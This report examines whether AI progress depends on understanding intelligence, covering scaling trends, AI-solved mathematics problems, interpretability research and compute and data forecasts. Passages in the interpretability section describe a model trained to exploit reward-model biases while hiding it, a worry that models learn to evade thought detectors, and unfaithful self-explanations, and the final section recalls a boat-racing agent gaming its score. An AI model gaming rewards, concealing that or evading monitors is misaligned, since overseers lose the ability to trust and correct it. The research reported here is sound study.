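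OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but the index did not speed up, possibly because the extra gains from pretraining replaced some of the gains from reinforcement learning instead of adding to them. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's index scores had therefore already begun rising faster while its pretraining loss was almost flat. It is also possible that the index does not capture all of the improvement from a lower loss, or that the measured loss overstates the improvement. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

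Even the acceleration of 2024 has more than one possible cause. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computation when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Three of the four ability measures it examined accelerated around that time. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind. If so, some of the gain on other benchmarks is specific to the kinds of tasks developers trained for.

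In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation competes with METR's judgement that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from using AI in research. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but the public scores are compatible with either account.

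### The computation behind the newest models

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. He said these included models that were the most capable available when they came out.

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so these Claude models used at most 2.6 times as much. If Anthropic had started from Llama's total and followed the trend for notable models, growth of about 4.1 times a year, it would have reached roughly 6 × 10^26 operations two years later. OpenAI may also not have needed large increases, at least in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, but labels this figure speculative.

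According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes that better methods account for most of the recent growth in ability. He thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run. Kaplan and McCandlish were listed first and second on the 2020 study that gave developers much of their confidence in scaling.

The disclosures seem to fit the view that computation drives progress through reinforcement learning, synthetic text and experiments as well as through larger training runs. They are hard to reconcile with the view that ability comes mainly from making each new run larger. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, so the size of a final run does not show how much computation a company used to make it possible.

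A larger role for better methods does not by itself bring back the ceiling, but it would if those methods depended on knowing how trained models produce their abilities. Pachocki describes pretraining as simple and hard to interpret, and calls what it produces "an alien mind". His account suggests that OpenAI has learned much more about how to train models than about how they work. However, neither company has published most of the methods behind its gains in 2026, so outsiders cannot classify them as they can the earlier methods in Barnett's catalogue. Some may have required more insight than the disclosed improvements did.

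### Open problems in mathematics

A high benchmark score may show only that a model has learned to do what many people can already do. Open problems in mathematics are a better test of whether models can exceed human ability, because nobody has written a solution for the models to copy and the results are unusually easy to check.

Progress on open mathematical problems was abrupt. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving such problems to its models for more than a year, and that the models started producing groundbreaking results once the company switched to one with a loss of about 0.76. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single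 year was four. The ranking measures attention rather than difficulty, but many mathematicians knew about these problems and had not solved them.

Three of the results were answers that no person had found, and each was checked in a different way. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one point in space into another. The Jacobian determinant is a number that describes how such a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial rule can reverse the first. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions.

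Checking a counterexample of this kind takes only a short calculation, which confirms that the determinant is constant and that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so that no rule can recover both. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Ashby's argument requires that solutions be easier to check than to find.

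In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Such checking requires experts who can follow every step. It would become a bottleneck if models produced correct proofs much faster than people could read them, or proofs that no one could follow.

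A proof checker can remove much of this bottleneck. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. To trust the result, people have to confirm that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, that the proof assumes nothing improper, and that the checker works, but they do not have to read every line.

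If the ceiling argument means that a machine cannot solve a problem its makers cannot solve, these results refute it. They also exceed what averaging or selecting among human experts could achieve, at least if averaging means voting on answers the experts already have. A model may still have built each solution largely from mathematicians' published techniques. That would make the model more dependent on human work, but human mathematicians also build on published techniques.

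It is less clear what produced the jump. Pachocki connects it to the fall in loss, while Mowshowitz replies that the two may have coincided because everything about the models was improving. The models that solved these problems had also gone through reinforcement learning, and mathematics provides plenty of clearly scored material for that training. Success at open problems also does not show that models are equally good at deciding which problems and concepts deserve attention. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI paper that may develop new theory instead of solving an existing problem, but a dispute about which earlier work it should have cited puts that reading in doubt. A proof checker can confirm that a theory's theorems are correct, but it cannot assess whether the theory is original or useful.

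Mathematics is also one of the best fields for a system that tries many ideas. A failed proof wastes little more than computation, whereas a failed medical treatment may harm a patient. Published reports of successes rarely include the number of failed attempts or the amount of human help, and the Riemann proof had a human co-author. These details matter for estimating the resources the next result will need. They matter less for whether machines can surpass the human level in mathematics, because a checked proof is valid however many attempts came before it.

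### Missing controls, private data and few models

Each new model in these records differs from the last in several ways at once, including size, training data, training methods and reinforcement learning. A company could separate the effects of computation and methods by training two more models, one with last year's methods and this year's computation, and the other the reverse. Gundlach and colleagues made roughly this kind of comparison with small models. At the largest scale, each extra model would take up chips that the company could use for its next product, and neither company's published record includes such a pair.

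Outsiders lack the data to fill the gap. OpenAI's test consists of private code, and Microsoft could use it only with OpenAI's permission. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Each company also chose which figures to release and published them in support of a policy position, though this does not make the figures wrong. OpenAI released its losses while proposing limits based partly on loss, and Anthropic released its figures while arguing that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Anthropic has also asked lawmakers to lower the threshold at which safety rules apply from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Disclosing that its best models fall below the current threshold supports that request.

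The sample contains few models, and some may not be independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so they may share one pretraining run and count as a single observation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of Anthropic's unreleased models in METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and suspects that each pair shares a pretrained model. dprkay redrew the chart with different selections of models and found that the scores also fit a single large jump followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

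OpenAI's faster decline in loss covers only the nine months since February 2026. Over such a short period, a lasting acceleration would look much the same as a one-time release of stored-up research, but the two lead to very different forecasts. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 in November 2026. From there, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027 at the recent rate, but not until the second half of 2029 at the rate before 2026.

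## Studies of how well developers understand trained models

Deep learning counts against the ceiling argument only if developers don't know how the models they train produce their abilities. If they did know, the models' success would be compatible with the premise that designers must understand what they build.

The companies that develop AI models admit that they do not know how the models work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that none of them dispute this, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, give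 a rough measure of this gap when they try to explain particular computations and report how often they succeed.

### How researchers trace a computation

Researchers can read every number in a network they have access to, but they have to work out what the numbers represent. Neurons are an obvious place to start. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that responds more or less strongly to each token. Many neurons each seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons.

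Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons with 30 million features. A feature is a substitute neuron that is usually inactive and often stands for something a person can name, such as Texas.
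2. Label the features by reading the passages of text that activate them.
3. For a single prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model gets wrong.
4. Remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings. The result is a circuit, a set of connected features that together do a job.
5. Suppress or activate the same features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the circuit predicts.

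In one case, the model had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out in two steps. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and that these combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

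Developers cannot find out how a model reaches an answer just by asking it. When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features computed that the total was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95. Asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to do arithmetic and to describe it through different processes.

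### How much of a model researchers can explain

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns without explaining why the model looks at one word and not another. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Leading models now often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that full circuit tracing still takes a lot of resources for long reasoning.

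Researchers also have trouble confirming that a circuit is the right one. The standard test replaces the computation outside the circuit and checks whether the model still gives the same output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that this replacement changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. Given two circuits of equal size, the test can therefore give a higher score to the one that reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even a correct circuit can be too large for anyone to understand.

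Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that in 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature that supposedly stood for God might respond to any text with a religious or awe-inspiring tone. These problems caused a period of pessimism.

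Two results from 2026 are more encouraging. In July, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how its internal activity affects its later output, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that these concepts form a privileged set that the model can report and use in reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside this set. The lens therefore makes a small but useful part of the model easier to read.

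In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, presented a more ambitious result. He argued that most neurons have a single main meaning and that researchers had given up on them too early. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and pointed flames. Other neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

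| What researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons interpreted in 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| Prompts with a satisfying account in 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |
| Neurons with one main meaning in 2026, from a sample of 500 | GPT-2 XL | about 70% |
| Neuron "poles" with one main job in 2026 | Qwen3-32B | about 90% |

A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can respond. Cammarata estimated that about another 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have two related jobs and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. He reported similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

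Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison because the two figures come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, from 1.7% to 70% within GPT-2 XL, though the standard for what counts as one meaning may have changed along with the tools. Sampling error in 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points, so the 70% depends much more on that standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Nanda as saying that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture".

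Nanda also doubts that knowing what each neuron does would fully explain a model, because a neuron that looks harmless alone may do something quite different in combination with another. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers would have to find out which ones do. A count of neurons also leaves out attention, as the circuits do.

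Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down the possibilities for the others, as in a crossword. He also finds that larger models have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Cammarata calls his audit preliminary, and the technical paper behind it has not yet appeared. If he is right, people may be able to understand very capable systems, which would weaken the premise about knowing. The premise about building would still fail, because OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, seven years before anyone could offer an account of most of its neurons.

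### Chess concepts that people learned from AlphaZero

GPT-2 was far below human level at most tasks, so explaining its neurons is weak evidence about whether people can understand abilities above their own. AlphaZero is a better test because it plays chess better than any person and learned without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in its network. The later *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

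They searched the network's internal activity for simple patterns that accompanied a plan lasting several moves. They kept a pattern only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI system could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles. Next they studied its calculations for those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint of the study gives their scores:

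| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players apparently had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16. If so, the group went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more aggressive square, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the natural square. That weakness allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards.

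The study is small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain may come from practice. Some may also come from easier puzzles in the final stage, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. At least one concept was not learned, since a player who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson missed it in another afterwards.

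The researchers selected concepts for being teachable, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They do show that people can learn some knowledge beyond the human level, which contradicts a strict reading of the premise about knowing. However, the grandmasters learned the purpose of AlphaZero's moves, not how its network computes them. They also learned this years after AlphaZero had mastered chess, so its designers could not have used the knowledge to build the program.

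### What developers already understand

Some researchers dispute the claim that developers don't know what they are making. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Developers know the architecture, the training objective and every step of arithmetic. They can repeat a computation exactly, or change one number and observe the effect, which no biologist can do with a brain.

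Lindsey and colleagues also compare their work to biology, but they stress that a simple training algorithm can, like evolution, produce extremely intricate mechanisms.

Potts and the people who call models black boxes differ mainly about how quickly knowledge of the mechanism can grow. Both can accept that developers know a great deal about the method, including scaling laws and much about the course of training, though OpenAI could not predict from this which abilities would appear at a given loss. Both can also accept that knowledge of the mechanism is far from complete, since Potts is defending a research programme, not claiming that it has succeeded. The ceiling argument needs the stronger claim that developers understood the mechanism before their systems worked, and Potts's objection does not show that they did.

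People sometimes build things long before they can explain them. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks to steam engines, which worked long before people understood how, and whose study led to thermodynamics. Engineers then used thermodynamics to design better engines, and knowledge of trained models might eventually help developers in the same way.

### Understanding as an input to training

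Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), by a researcher who worked on the AlphaZero study, calls current training guess-and-check. The essay proposes "intentional design", in which developers use interpretability to see what each example would teach a model and then choose which of those lessons it should learn.

Suppose a model trains on correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. Gradient descent makes it better at arithmetic and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the parameter update into labelled features so that developers can keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate part of the update fails, because the model then learns the same habit another way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this problem.

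The essay's main evidence comes from work on hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up. Goodfire used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect them and provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change. Goodfire reports that this worked well over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says the company has also used a related method, which finds problems in training data, on models as large as Kimi K3.

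Goodfire was founded to develop and apply interpretability, so it has a stake in the answer. Its evidence so far concerns removing unwanted behaviour, not adding abilities that ordinary training could not. The essay concedes that current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours and that researchers are only beginning to understand circuits. It also rejects writing networks by hand and presents intentional design as a better way to use computation, in keeping with Sutton's lesson. If Goodfire succeeds, developers who understand their models will get more from each training run. A lack of understanding would again limit capabilities only if training without it stopped working, and nothing in the essay suggests that it will.

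Critics worry that training on an interpretability tool will make the tool unreliable. *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that if developers penalise a model for bad thoughts that a detector finds, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and a different set for testing, but calls this solution hypothetical.

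The dispute matters because inspection could help people judge systems whose outputs they cannot check. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the automatic judges used for reinforcement learning, and not to reveal that it was doing so. One supposed bias favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

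The researchers in this case knew what kind of goal to look for, which developers of a new model would not. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that a circuit explaining average behaviour can miss a pathway that operates only on unusual prompts.

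## Forecasts and expert opinion on whether scaling will stall

Scaling could stall because developers run out of text, chips, electricity or money, or because larger training runs stop producing new abilities. Forecasters can put rough dates on the shortages because they can measure supplies such as text and electricity. It is harder to predict whether larger runs will keep producing new abilities, and researchers disagree. Either kind of stall would support the ceiling argument only if developers needed insight into intelligence to get past it. If they needed only more power stations or a better way to filter web pages, scaling would resume once they had them.

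### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known forecast of when developers will use up public human-written text. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

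Much of this text is too poor to train on, but developers can train on the good part several times. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10–40% of web text is usable once duplicates are gone, and that repeated passes can increase the effective amount of text up to fivefold. They estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The team combined this trend with a projection of computation and expected developers to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. The date is earlier if developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on extra text so that it costs less to run. Overtraining by a factor of five moves the date to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

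One recent figure suggests slower growth. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it assembled more than 32 trillion tokens for pretraining, about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier, which implies growth of about 1.4-fold a year. From 32 trillion tokens, a training set would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 at the older rate and around 2032 at the slower one, so the forecast range still looks reasonable. But DeepSeek is only one company, and if leading models use tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, as Patel estimates, the date could be much earlier.

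The same group has already revised its forecast once. In 2022 it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that a few repeated passes over the same text do little harm, which raised the estimate another two to five times. These engineering improvements postponed the predicted shortage by several years without explaining anything about intelligence.

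New sources of text would delay a shortage of training data by less than their size suggests, because demand grows exponentially. Social media and messaging apps might bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is also impractical, since ten million full-time typists would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

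A shortage of text would not stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more computation before levelling off. They say that progress after 2030 will need innovations such as synthetic text, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and they expect these to succeed because developers will spend more on them as text becomes scarce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes one possible source of new training text. A company can use extra computation to improve its model's answers to millions of users, then train the next model on the improved answers, which are slightly better than the first model could produce without the extra computation.

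The small experiments with limited data make such methods plausible but do not show how much they can achieve. The methods require knowledge of how to train models, not insight into intelligence.

### Chips, electricity and money

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

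| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across a network of sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
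| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits training because the steps must run in sequence, and each takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 5,000 times Llama's total, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips. Others consider data the first limit, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) holds that computation is no longer the primary bottleneck.

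The electricity estimate depends on expected engineering gains. Llama's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that saving, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large as Llama's would need about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. US power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. In a later study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4–16 gigawatts.

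Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that delays in expanding computing capacity would grow. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computation adds about a year to the wait. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

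In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between generations of chips.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its June 2026 list shows a site with capacity equivalent to 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, nothing larger until October 2027, and a largest planned site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. Because the record grows in jumps, a year without a new one would be weak evidence of a stall.

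Money may be the tighter limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. AI developers' own spending on computation was still growing, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

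The projected training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030 still looks feasible. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. To reach the projected size, developers would need to increase their largest runs about threefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, which is slower than the fivefold annual growth since 2020. They may decide not to, since most of the Claude models of 2026 needed far less compute.

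Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. Developers can overcome shortages of chips and electricity without any insight into intelligence, but investors will keep paying only if they expect better models to earn the money back. If larger runs stopped producing useful abilities, investors could withdraw funding long before electricity ran short.

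### How a slowdown in computation would delay progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay new AI capabilities. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

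Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training computation *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*. In the second, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on the computation *E* that developers use for experiments, with *λ* setting how much extra experiments help and *β* setting how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*. If training and experiments also take constant shares of total computation, the growth rates of *A*, *C* and the horizon are all proportional to that of the total. If growth in computation then slows to half its former rate, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

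Whitfill and colleagues forecast dates using OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows.

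The evidence for the forecasting model is limited. The researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. A version of the forecast that allows for this delays the ability to do week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two years in the main version.

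The model's most important omission is research labour. Experiments are its only input to better algorithms, so AI systems cannot speed up research by contributing ideas. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, with a halving of computation growth slowing the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change it much more, and the omission is more serious than it seemed in 2025 because METR has since judged that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. The 2026 results do not test the forecast, because the projected slowdown has not begun.

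A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts a longer delay. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. New human text would run out at about the same time. According to the post, progress could be slow for decades if reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that a base model already has. Both forecasts allow that a slowdown could be avoided through ideas that produce more progress from each experiment or training run. Such ideas have so far come mainly from engineering and trial and error.

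### What surveys of experts found

The survey that critics of scaling cite most often is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and accompanied its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to the summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, so people with direct experience of the largest training runs were probably a small minority.

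According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's panel of 24 researchers said existing systems had trouble with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not keep learning after training, and lacked a structured memory of past events.

The question was whether scaling is enough for AGI. A respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect scaling to produce machines that surpass people at mathematics, or expect a few training improvements to supply what is missing. Another answer is closer to the ceiling argument. The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents thought human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning built from explicit concepts and rules. If they are right, designers will have to work out part of the mechanism themselves.

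The Forecasting Research Institute has instead asked a panel about dates. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote out their reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Lagging in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date, so a forecast of 2050 does not imply that the respondent expected scaling to stall.

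Both surveys predate most of the relevant results. The AAAI panel finished in spring 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old. The 2026 panel answered before the Jacobian counterexample and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some forecasters update more often, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its forecasters' timelines became slightly shorter.

### Why some researchers expect scaling to fall short

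Several prominent researchers have left large AI companies because they expect the current approach to fall short. In July 2026, the publication Transformer described their ventures in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The researchers disagree about what is missing, and so about how much designers would have to understand about intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks training runs are now so large that the field has returned to research, "just with big computers". His argument implies that developers need new ideas, but those ideas need not explain intelligence, just as the transformer did not.

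Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models, which have to predict every word, spend effort on details that don't matter, as do models that have to predict every pixel. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and then predicts the summary. He wants to combine this with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that a system can plan. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen before.

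Transformer reports mixed evidence on whether language models already form world models. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Another model learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet its internal map contained impossible routes. LeCun's approach requires more of designers than scaling does, because they have to decide what kind of thing a system should predict. Training would still determine the contents of the world model. Current world models need far more data, and Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds them, compares them to GPT-2.

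David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, wants systems to learn from experience without imitating people. He studied under Sutton and shares his view that intelligence comes from trying things and learning from the results. In 2026, Silver raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. His approach follows Sutton's lesson and needs less human knowledge than pretraining does. Its main difficulty is judging results. In an early OpenAI experiment, a system meant to win a boat race learned to drive in circles collecting points. A similar error would be much more serious in a system that runs a hospital.

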